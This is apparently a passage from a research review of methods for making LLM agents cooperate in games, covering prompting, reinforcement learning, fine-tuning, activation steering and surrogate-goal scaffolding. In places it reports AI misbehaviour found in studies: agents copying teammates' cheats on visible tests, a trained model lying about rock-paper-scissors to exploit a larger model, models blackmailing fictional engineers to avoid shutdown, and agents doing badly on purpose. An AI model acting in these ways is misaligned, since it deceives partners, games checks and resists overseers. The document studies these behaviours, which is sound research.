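The rule was still in the prompt, and nobody had exploited these agents, so neither a missing instruction nor retaliation explains the change. Many agents wrote that the acceptance showed the cheat was allowed. Telling agents in the prompt that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests had a similar effect, even without a teammate. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The sentence gives the agent a reason to think that passing matters more than the rule, though it doesn't permit cheating.

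Models differed greatly here too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view.

A teammate's cheat also shows other agents how to pass the test, whereas an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma already knows how to defect, so the 94% figure doesn't estimate how often agents would copy a defection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises another doubt about a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board, because the agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by choosing what each agent saw.

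Restating the rule helped, but mainly when the cheat had not been marked as accepted. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat was unmarked.

A bad example also influenced agents after the task in which they saw it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new conversation thus removed most of the effect, with the same instruction and model.

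## Training models to cooperate

Training changes the model's weights, so its effect doesn't depend on keeping an instruction in the agent's context. Rather than only instructing an agent in a prompt to punish exploitation, developers can train it over thousands of games and reinforce whatever behavior scores well. But exploiting the other player often scores well, so training can reinforce that too.

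### Rewarding each agent for its own score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied this to open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Two agents played each other, and each earned rewards only for its own points. In every game and every family, average scores ended at the level two greedy agents get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above that level and drifted down to it.

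Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the world. When an agent defects against a partner that cooperates, it scores more than usual, so training makes it defect more. The partner learns the same way. Once both usually defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses points.

The experiment used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but with the moves called A and B and the game's name left out. In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both can see all the values. They state how many items they want, and if the requests exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests. Over time, both do best by leaving each item to whoever values it more, but in any single round an agent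 gains by asking for everything.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each agent gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

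Training of this kind also produced agents that could exploit much larger models. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win a growing share of the points. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. A company that trained a negotiating agent solely to maximize the company's profits could unintentionally create one that exploits other agents.

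Rewarding each agent for the two players' combined score produces cooperation, but greedy agents can exploit it. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 49.9 points a round with each other, close to the maximum. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted an agent that cooperates with cooperators and can't be exploited by anyone else. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method Duque and colleagues developed for small neural networks. The method rewards an agent for helping the other player when the agent's own recent rounds went well, and for withholding help when they went badly.

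The method starts from a quantity called the advantage. For a given round, this is the score an agent collects from that round onwards, minus the average it collects in other games that began under the same random conditions. A positive advantage means that things went better than usual. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

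$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1$$

Here $t$ is the current round and $k$ stands for each earlier round. $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ are the agent's and the other player's advantages in round $t$, and $A_k^1$ is the agent's advantage in round $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and gives older rounds less weight. $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term, and setting $\beta = 0$ leaves only ordinary reinforcement learning.

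Suppose there has been one earlier round and it went badly for the agent, with an advantage of −1. The agent now makes a generous move, which gives it an advantage of 0.5 and the other player an advantage of 2. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the added term is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 \times (0.9 \times -1) = -0.81$$

The total is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31, so training makes generosity less likely in this situation, although the agent's own advantage alone would have made it more likely. If the earlier round had gone well, with an advantage of +1, the added term would be +0.81 and would make generosity more likely. The table shows the direction of the added term in all four cases.

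| | Current move helps the other player | Current move hurts the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier rounds went well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Earlier rounds went badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

This pushes the agent towards something like tit-for-tat, without anyone having to define what counts as cooperation in a particular game. The calculation uses the other player's scores only during training, so the finished agent sees no more than any other player would.

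If $\beta$, which sets the strength of the added term, is too small, agents still become greedy, and if it is too large, they can learn to do badly on purpose because that increases the term. Variety in opponents also mattered. In half of the training games, the agent faced an earlier version of itself, and without these older opponents it became greedy in Split No-Comm.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, eight times in each game with different random seeds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents generally cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected, giving up only one point over ten rounds. The next table shows average points per round in the other two games. The first number in each pair is the score of the player named first.

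| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage Alignment with a copy** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment with a cooperator** | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment with a greedy agent** | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| **Cooperator with a greedy agent** | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Greedy agent with a copy** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The trained agents gave up very little to greedy opponents, but they took advantage of unconditional cooperators, especially in Split No-Comm. Some of this exploitation probably comes from failed runs. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the averages include them. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split earned the greedy score of 27.5 when playing copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46, not far below the 49.9 of agents trained on the combined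 score. A developer could test the finished agents and discard the failures.

For comparison, Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model with instructions for playing tit-for-tat in each game, including that it was "crucial" to follow the strategy exactly. This worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model only has to copy a letter, but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model has to compare values or judge whether its partner lied. This is evidence that training helps a small model do what it can't do from instructions alone, though a larger model might well follow those prompts better.

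When a new agent was trained to earn as much as it could against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by exploiting its opponent. Training one agent well may therefore improve the behavior of others that learn by playing against it, even if their developers care only about profit.

### Teaching by example

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies rather than learn by trial and error. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it in *You Only Align Once* to create agents that persuade others to cooperate. In their study, two teams of five play a ten-round version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each team discusses its move before taking a majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more.

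Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples from a larger model, Kimi-K2, which they had prompted to write arguments that engaged with what teammates had said and appealed to everyone's welfare. One fine-tuned agent among four unmodified copies raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, and a team of five fine-tuned agents cooperated 95.6% of the time. When the single fine-tuned agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%, so most of the increase came from its arguments.

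The effect also appeared in a public goods game, which has no team vote. The unmodified agents' average contribution rose by a quarter, from 58.5 to 73.4, as the number of fine-tuned agents grew from 0 to 4. The first fine-tuned agent raised the average by 7.3 and the fourth by only 1.6.

Prompting a stronger model sometimes worked better than training a weaker one. With a cooperative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro influenced the team more than the fine-tuned Qwen agent did. Although Kimi-K2 had written the Qwen agent's training examples, it influenced the team less than that agent did.

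Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the training examples don't exercise, so Hsing and colleagues tested the model before and after on two standard benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two versions' scores differed by one answer out of 1,319. On HumanEval, a programming test, both versions solved 83 of 164 problems, though each solved 13 that the other missed.

Neither benchmark would show whether the agents had lost the ability to judge when to stop cooperating, and they may well lack it. Hsing and colleagues deliberately removed examples that argued for retaliation. According to an appendix, the opposing team in the main experiments always defected. Against such a team, an agent's team loses 6 points a round by cooperating, compared with 3 by defecting. Cooperating raises the two teams' combined score from −6 to 0, but only because the defectors gain.

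The same persuasive ability can spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained another agent on arguments for defecting and placed it in a team of Llama 3.1 8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

Training examples can also come from a formula instead of another model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes one agent fine-tuned on choices that maximize its own payoff and another on choices that also give weight to a moral term. In a trust game, the moral agent had an investment rate of 99% and a reciprocation rate of 88%. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, both agents always proposed an equal split, so a test of proposals alone would not have distinguished them.

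### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering can change a model's behavior without changing its prompt or retraining its weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations while the model writes its answer. The operator can turn steering on or off for each reply, but needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide.

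Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built such a list for altruism. They had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas with prompts that encouraged altruism and again with prompts that discouraged it. They recorded the average activations at layer 20 for each answer and subtracted the second set from the first. The average difference is a vector $x$, which points from less altruistic answers to more altruistic ones. During a game, they replaced the activations $a$ at that layer with

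$$\tilde{a} = a + s\,x$$

where $s$ is the strength. In a dictator game with $100 to divide, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 at a strength of 3. At higher strengths its replies became less coherent, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Negative strengths, which should make the model more selfish, had weak and inconsistent effects.

Steering can change a model's language more than its behavior. Sun and Zhang also made a vector for forgiveness and used it in a trust game where the other player had already betrayed the model. The steered model sounded more forgiving but sent less money, and its stated reason was to rebuild confidence cautiously. A separate vector for what the model expects of others changed its predictions more than the altruism vector did. This may let experimenters separate a model's generosity from its trust, which prompts easily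 mix.

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered models with vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, some of which match recognizable ideas. One feature in Llama 3 8B responds to talk of good and bad faith. In the fourth round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the model defected 47% of the time when Chojnacki added this feature and 75% when he subtracted it. Without steering, it defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature reduced defection by about 23 points. A feature's name is also a poor guide to its effect. In a small Gemma model, a feature for trust changed the defection rate by only three points.

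Chojnacki averaged these rates over all 64 possible histories of the first three rounds, and the good-faith feature had a fairly steady effect across them. It therefore seems to make the model more cooperative in general, even towards a player that has defected every time. Advantage Alignment avoids this problem by making cooperation depend on how earlier rounds went. The usable strengths also differed between models, and too high a strength could make a model answer with something other than a move.

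### From written principles to weights

Developers of commercial assistants want a general character that will handle situations they did not foresee, so they often begin with a written description of it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete version of this process for three small open models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a loving assistant or one devoted to human flourishing. With these statements in its system prompt, a larger model answered a set of questions in character. Each small model answered the same questions without the statements, and the researchers trained it to favor the larger model's answers over its own. Finally, each small model wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

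In effect, this moves a system prompt into the model's weights. The final stage of training helped the character persist. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer and the trained model continued from it. A classifier then predicted the intended character from the continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.79 after the first stage and 0.95 after both, where 1 is perfect accuracy.

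The training reduced general ability only slightly, though perhaps more than Maiya and colleagues suggest. They describe notable losses only for a deliberately harmful character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from about 55% to 48% with either the loving or the flourishing character.

Anthropic uses a related approach on a much larger scale. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces the growth of the company's constitution from a 2022 research version of fewer than 350 words. The version that Askell and colleagues published in January 2026 has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Willison also reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, and that Askell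 then confirmed Anthropic had used the text in training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses.

Anthropic has measured some effects of this training. In earlier tests, models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) followed up on these tests in *Teaching Claude Why*, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about an AI that behaves well. According to a summary on the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the training texts were unrelated to the test.

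Narrower training can improve a model's test score but leave it behaving worse in situations unlike the ones it trained on. According to a passage from Anthropic's report, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios designed to tempt it. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Similarly, a developer who trains and tests an agent on the Prisoner's Dilemma could get a good score from an agent that cooperates poorly in other situations.

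These blackmail tests did not measure cooperation in social dilemmas. The closest evidence comes from Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, where Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperated with its copies when the prompt included a story, but not when the experimenters removed it. If the principles that Weiss found contributed to this cooperation, they did so only when the prompt described something at stake besides points.

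### Whether trained cooperation lasts

Trained cooperation can carry over to games that the model did not practice. In *The Memory Curse*, fine-tuning on one game raised cooperation in three others. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned agents on team voting and then tested them in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents have to trade sugar and spice in pairs to survive. A population of fine-tuned agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents. Starvation killed 15% of the fine-tuned agents and 87% of the unmodified ones.

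Both populations had a prompt telling them to put their own interests first, so the result also suggests that the effect of training can persist despite a contrary instruction. But trade in Sugarscape keeps both partners alive, so a selfish agent that understood its situation would trade too. The fine-tuned agents may just have been better at seeing this.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested contrary prompts more directly. Singh trained Gemma 2 27B on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an extra reward for good moral reasoning as judged by another model. The trained and untrained models then read short stories about ethical choices, with role prompts telling them to set ethics aside. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less ethical, these prompts worsened the untrained model's choices by 0.175 on average and the trained model's by 0.030. Training with random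 rewards gave almost no protection. The untrained model had already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so the benefit probably came from the reward for reasoning rather than from learning to cooperate in the game.

This protection was incomplete. When the prompt assigned the role of a well-known scheming character from fiction, the trained model's score still rose from 0.045 to 0.167. Its accuracy on a benchmark of ethical judgments was also about 11 points lower than the untrained model's. The results for the smaller Llama model were too uncertain to show whether training helped. A safety instruction in the prompt was a weak substitute for training and often made the smaller models behave worse. Steering the untrained model by adding one vector from the trained model worked better, recovering 83% of the average benefit, but obtaining that vector requires training a model first.

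Maiya and colleagues compared system prompts, steering and training by telling models to drop any role-play. System prompts often failed, steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and training was the most reliable on average. The test favors training to some extent, because one of the instructions tells the model to answer in line with its "real identity", so a model that abandons a prompted character is doing what the user asked. The experiment shows that training changed the models' default manner, but an instruction to exploit a negotiating partner would be a different kind of pressure.

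Further training is probably the greater threat. Piche and colleagues trained open models that tended to cooperate, and the models lost that tendency when each agent was rewarded for its own score. Kimi K2.6 became less willing to cooperate with copies of itself after training on a game that rewarded defection. Anthropic's evidence is more encouraging. ice-ice-bear describes a test in which the company trained several versions of a small Claude model on different initial data, then applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned before the reinforcement learning remained better aligned than the others afterward.

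That later training had goals similar to the constitution's, so it was a fairly easy test. In a separate study of AI agents that find ways to fix alignment failures, Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. For cooperation, the obvious experiment is to continue training an Advantage Alignment agent with its own profits as the reward, against opponents that are easy to exploit. There seems to be no such published result.

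A developer who replaces the base model loses the trained weights and has to repeat the training, which may not work on the new model. Piche and colleagues applied the settings they had used for Qwen to Olmo 3 7B, and all three runs broke down after about 400 steps, with the model producing malformed text. Hsing and colleagues' procedure also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, where one fine-tuned agent raised its team's cooperation from 62.7% to 97.0%. This may be because they trained the model to imitate examples, which is usually more stable than the reinforcement learning Piche and colleagues used. A developer can reuse the written principles, examples and tests with each new model, but has to measure the resulting cooperation again.

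## Prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding compared on one task

Most evidence about prompting and training comes from separate studies with different models and games. Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with an untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat, but used only one small model. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding on the same task. Scaffolding is ordinary software that calls a model several times with separate prompts and combines the results. The task was to change how an agent responds to one unusual kind of threat without changing its other behavior.

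### Deflecting a threat

In one scenario, David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants to sell him a listing in its online directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant if he doesn't buy it. An AI agent negotiating for David might refuse, and if ScamCo then carried out its threat, both sides would lose money.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that David gives the agent to draw threats away from what he cares about. Suppose the agent treats a threat to burn $1,000 of ScamCo's own money exactly as it would a threat to spend $1,000 on rumors. ScamCo can then pressure the agent just as much by threatening to burn money. If the agent refuses and ScamCo burns the money, David loses nothing.

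According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post a year later. The center, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, helped fund the experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows why the agent has to treat the two threats alike. The listing costs $2,000, the rumors would cost David $20,000, and ScamCo always spends the $1,000 if the agent refuses.

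| ScamCo's threat | Chance that the agent gives in | ScamCo's average gain | David's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread rumors | 60% | $800 | $9,200 |
| Burn money | 60% | $800 | $1,200 |
| Burn money | 30% | −$100 | $600 |
| Burn money | 90% | $1,700 | $1,800 |

If the agent gives in to money-burning threats only 30% of the time, ScamCo does better to keep threatening to spread rumors, and David is no safer than before. If the agent gives in 90% of the time, ScamCo earns more than it could with rumors, so David has made himself a more attractive target. At 60%, ScamCo earns the same from either threat, and David loses far less if ScamCo chooses to burn money.

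Equal treatment gives ScamCo no reason to switch. A research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. The agent could instead give in less often to ordinary threats, but this could hurt David if ScamCo has never heard of surrogate goals and threatens to spread rumors anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues tested equal treatment, partly because they expected it to be harder to achieve.

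The new goal should also be unrelated to the old one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of someone who fears being killed and adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder. A single death threat would then target both goals. Even with unrelated goals, someone might threaten both at once to apply as much pressure as possible.

### Four ways to add the goal

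The simplest method is one long prompt that explains surrogate goals, tells the model to treat threats to burn money the same as ordinary threats, and gives short examples of what does and doesn't count as a money-burning threat. It includes no sample decisions because the right decision depends on the model. If a model gives in to an ordinary threat a quarter of the time, it should give in to the money-burning version equally often, and a single sample answer can't show that.

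The scaffolding method splits the task into three prompts:

1. Detect whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, rewrite the text so that the person threatens to spend the same amount on something harmful instead.
3. Decide how to respond to the rewritten text, or to the original text if there was nothing to rewrite.

In the restaurant case, the model that makes the decision is told only that ScamCo will spread rumors. Each step runs separately, so its context contains neither the threat to burn money nor any explanation of surrogate goals. If detection and rewriting are perfect, the model must respond as it would to an ordinary threat, because its input is an ordinary threat. If all the steps ran in a single context, the model might give in less often because it could take into account that burning the money can't hurt David. An explanation full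 of game theory might also lead it to answer as a game theorist would.

A variant of this method used a fine-tuned model for the rewriting step. Oesterheld and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 71 pairs of money-burning and ordinary threats and kept 30 pairs for testing.

The fourth method was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 to make the whole decision itself. In one version, the researchers collected the model's own responses to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same responses to the matching money-burning threats. The training responses therefore contained reasoning about rumors even when the prompt was about burning money. The researchers thought this mismatch might confuse the model, but the training worked well. Training on GPT-4's responses worked less well, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. The training data also included ordinary threats, to keep the model's responses to them unchanged,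 and pointless threats, which the model should ignore.

### Measuring whether two responses match

GPT-4 wrote the 101 scenarios, and people checked each one twice and corrected most of them. Every scenario had an ordinary threat, a money-burning threat and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. For end-to-end fine-tuning, Oesterheld and colleagues used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

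The researchers first had to give the models suitable behavior to copy. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made equal treatment trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones. So they wrote a basic prompt telling the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, which means the "default behavior" in this study is partly a product of prompting too.

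For each scenario $s$, let $p_s$ be the chance that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and $q_s$ the chance that the modified model gives in to the money-burning threat. The main measure is the mean squared difference over all scenarios:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(q_s - p_s)^2\big]$$

A score of 0 means the two probabilities match in every scenario. The experimenters couldn't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimated each from 20 responses, which adds error. If both true probabilities are 50%, even a perfect method would look poor, because chance alone produces an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points.

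They corrected for this by subtracting the amount that chance would be expected to add. With $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ for the observed shares and $n$ for the number of responses, the estimate for one scenario is

$$(\hat q - \hat p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1} - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n-1}$$

For example, if a model gives in to the ordinary threat in 10 of 20 responses and to the money-burning threat in 12 of 20, the squared difference is 0.010 and the correction is about 0.026, so the estimate is about −0.016. The estimate can be negative even though a true squared difference can't, and averaging it over many scenarios gives an unbiased result.

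### How the methods compared

End-to-end fine-tuning matched the two responses best, followed closely by the three-step method. The single prompt did much worse, and it also noticeably changed responses to ordinary threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged.

The evidence that the three-step method beats the single prompt is stronger than the evidence on how it compares with fine-tuning. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so the two methods can't be compared on the stronger models. On GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable results for just 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite a threat.

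A method can also change behavior it was not meant to change. For instance, an agent with this surrogate goal might waste David's money on campaigning against an art installation in which someone burns banknotes. The researchers tested for such effects using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. They measured how much each method changed the model's chance of acting to save the money.

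| Method | Approximate change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with reasoning | just over 5 |
| Fine-tuned model, also given the single prompt | 9 |
| Single prompt, without reasoning | more than 10 |

These figures are root-mean-square differences, so the average change may have been smaller. The 9-point change can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the fine-tuned model was also given the single prompt. The three-step method has an advantage here because the deciding model receives the original text with nothing added unless the detector finds a threat to burn money. When the text contains no such threat, only a mistake by the detector can change the model's behavior.

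The single prompt had erratic effects on unrelated tasks. It made Claude 3 Opus much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and character, which an operator checking only its test scores would have missed. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the ability tests.

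### Why the single prompt did worse

The three-step method is made of prompts, so these results don't show that training beats prompting. The method came close to fine-tuning without changing the model's weights, and it had the smallest side effects. On this task, the arrangement of the prompts mattered more than whether the model was trained.

The experiment can't show which part of that arrangement helped. Splitting the task into steps may make it easier, and hiding the earlier steps from the deciding model may keep them from influencing its decision. Asking a model to detect, rewrite and decide within one context would separate these explanations, but Oesterheld and colleagues left that test to future work.

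The single prompt also had to overcome a conflicting instruction. The basic prompt told models to ignore any threat that does not harm the user, and one of its examples of an ineffective threat, "I will waste my resources on useless actions", describes burning money almost exactly. The surrogate-goal prompt stated that it took priority, but the model was still given both instructions when it decided. The three-step method avoided the conflict because the deciding model was given a harmful threat. Some conflict is hard to avoid, since a sensible agent would normally ignore a threat to burn money, but a different basic prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

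The comparison also tested only one prompt. The researchers revised it a few times after reading the models' reasoning, but a better one may exist. The models were fine-tuned in April 2024, two years before the study came out, and nobody repeated the comparison on later versions. Newer models may follow the prompt more closely. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk says in its agenda that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about this family of strategies, even with substantial explanation in the prompt. That is an informal impression of how models do at research work, which is harder than following one instruction.

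The three-step method would also be harder to use in real negotiations. The agents in the study could only give in or refuse, so a decision about rumors applied directly to a threat to burn money. If an agent could also answer ScamCo with a positive advertising campaign, the matching response to burning money would be unclear. An agent that could write to the police would need a fourth step to turn a letter about rumors into one about burning money. The software also has to run the detector on every incoming message, which adds computation, and errors can build up. If the detector and the rewriter each succeed 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both succeed only about 90% of the time.

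The experiments included no agent that made threats, so they show whether a model can hold a surrogate goal but not whether the goal would protect anyone. For it to work, ScamCo would have to know about the goal and believe the agent has it. Scaffolding may have an advantage because an operator can show the other side the code and prompts, whereas nobody can read a goal directly from a model's weights. ScamCo would still need proof that the agent runs that code.

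The same arrangement might reduce some of the accidental prompt effects described in earlier sections. One call could rewrite every situation in a standard layout, and another could decide without seeing the original. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a similar link to fairness, where a model should treat comparable applicants from different groups alike. But the standard layout would itself affect cooperation, just as removing the stories from the scenarios did in Cobben and colleagues' study.

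### Putting lessons in the prompt

An operator can also add lessons from earlier games to an agent's prompt, which requires no training. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested this in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* with groups of four models: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The groups played a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, then a four-player version, then a three-round public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the software placed at the start of later prompts.

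The final test was a ten-round public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and the software multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Players could then pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The table shows the average number of tokens each player earned in about 30 trials per condition.

| Lessons in the prompt | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| From the short public goods game only | 199.0 |
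| From all three earlier games, in random order | 182.0 |
| From all three earlier games, in the planned order | 153.6 |
| Generic advice after the same three games | 251.1 |

The full set of lessons lowered earnings by 27.4%. Generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully" did no such harm, so the content of the lessons probably caused the loss. Defecting makes sense in a very short Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents applied that conclusion to a longer game where cooperation could raise earnings. One DeepSeek agent cited the earlier lessons as its reason for defecting from the first round onward. Madmoun and Lahlou call this pattern "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they classified from agents with the full lessons, compared with less than 5% from agents with generic advice.

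Pessimism about cooperation can't be the whole explanation. If nobody contributes and nobody punishes, each player ends with 200 tokens, and any contribution raises the group's average. Agents with the full lessons averaged only 154, so they must have lost an average of at least 46 tokens to punishment. The lessons may also have encouraged punishment. An agent given only the lessons from the short public goods game cited them when it punished a player for contributing 10 tokens while others gave 12 to 15.

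The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate experiment with apparently the same game and no lessons, agents earned 184.4 tokens, 27 fewer than the table's group without lessons. Earnings fell by 58 tokens with the full lessons, about twice that difference.

Madmoun and Lahlou did not fine-tune any models, so their results don't show whether training on the same games would have done similar damage. In *The Memory Curse*, a cooperative habit learned through fine-tuning carried over to new games, so whether the habit is useful probably depends on the choice of examples in both prompting and fine-tuning. One advantage of prompting is that the lessons are easy to delete.

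### Letting agents send one word

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a simple change to the software around the agents, which let each agent send the group one word before choosing. In a four-player Stag Hunt, each player earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing and hare hunters got 3. Four different models never hunted the stag without communication, but hunted it 96.7% of the time when they could send the one-word messages.

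In this game, an agent that wants to hunt the stag benefits from saying so honestly, since it needs the others to join in. In a public goods game, however, an agent can gain by promising a contribution and then keeping its tokens. When Madmoun and Lahlou added one-word messages to the public goods game with punishment, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the available tokens, which would look like a success on its own, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Under the game's rules, contributions of 71% would have given each player about 285 tokens without punishment, so punishment took away more than half of that.

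Messages raised both contributions and earnings when the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns a full token to the contributor for each token contributed, so players lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

### Changing the prompt of a trained model

Operators still prompt the models they fine-tune, so it matters how fine-tuning and prompting work together. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* compared GPT-4o with its two fine-tuned versions, the "rational" (self-interested) one and the "moral" one, in a pricing game between two firms. The training examples came from simple economic games, not from pricing. Each model set prices under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion and under one that emphasized competition.

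| Model | Prompt that encouraged collusion | Prompt that emphasized competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Rational version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral version | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

Changing the prompt affected GPT-4o's prices the most and the moral version's the least. Training therefore weakened the prompt's influence but did not eliminate it, since all three models charged more than the competitive price when the prompt encouraged collusion.

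That steadiness helps customers if someone writes a prompt that leads to collusion, even by accident. But it would also make it harder for a firm to use a prompt to correct an agent that charges too little. Under the competitive prompt, the moral version's low prices were good for customers but probably cost its own firm money.
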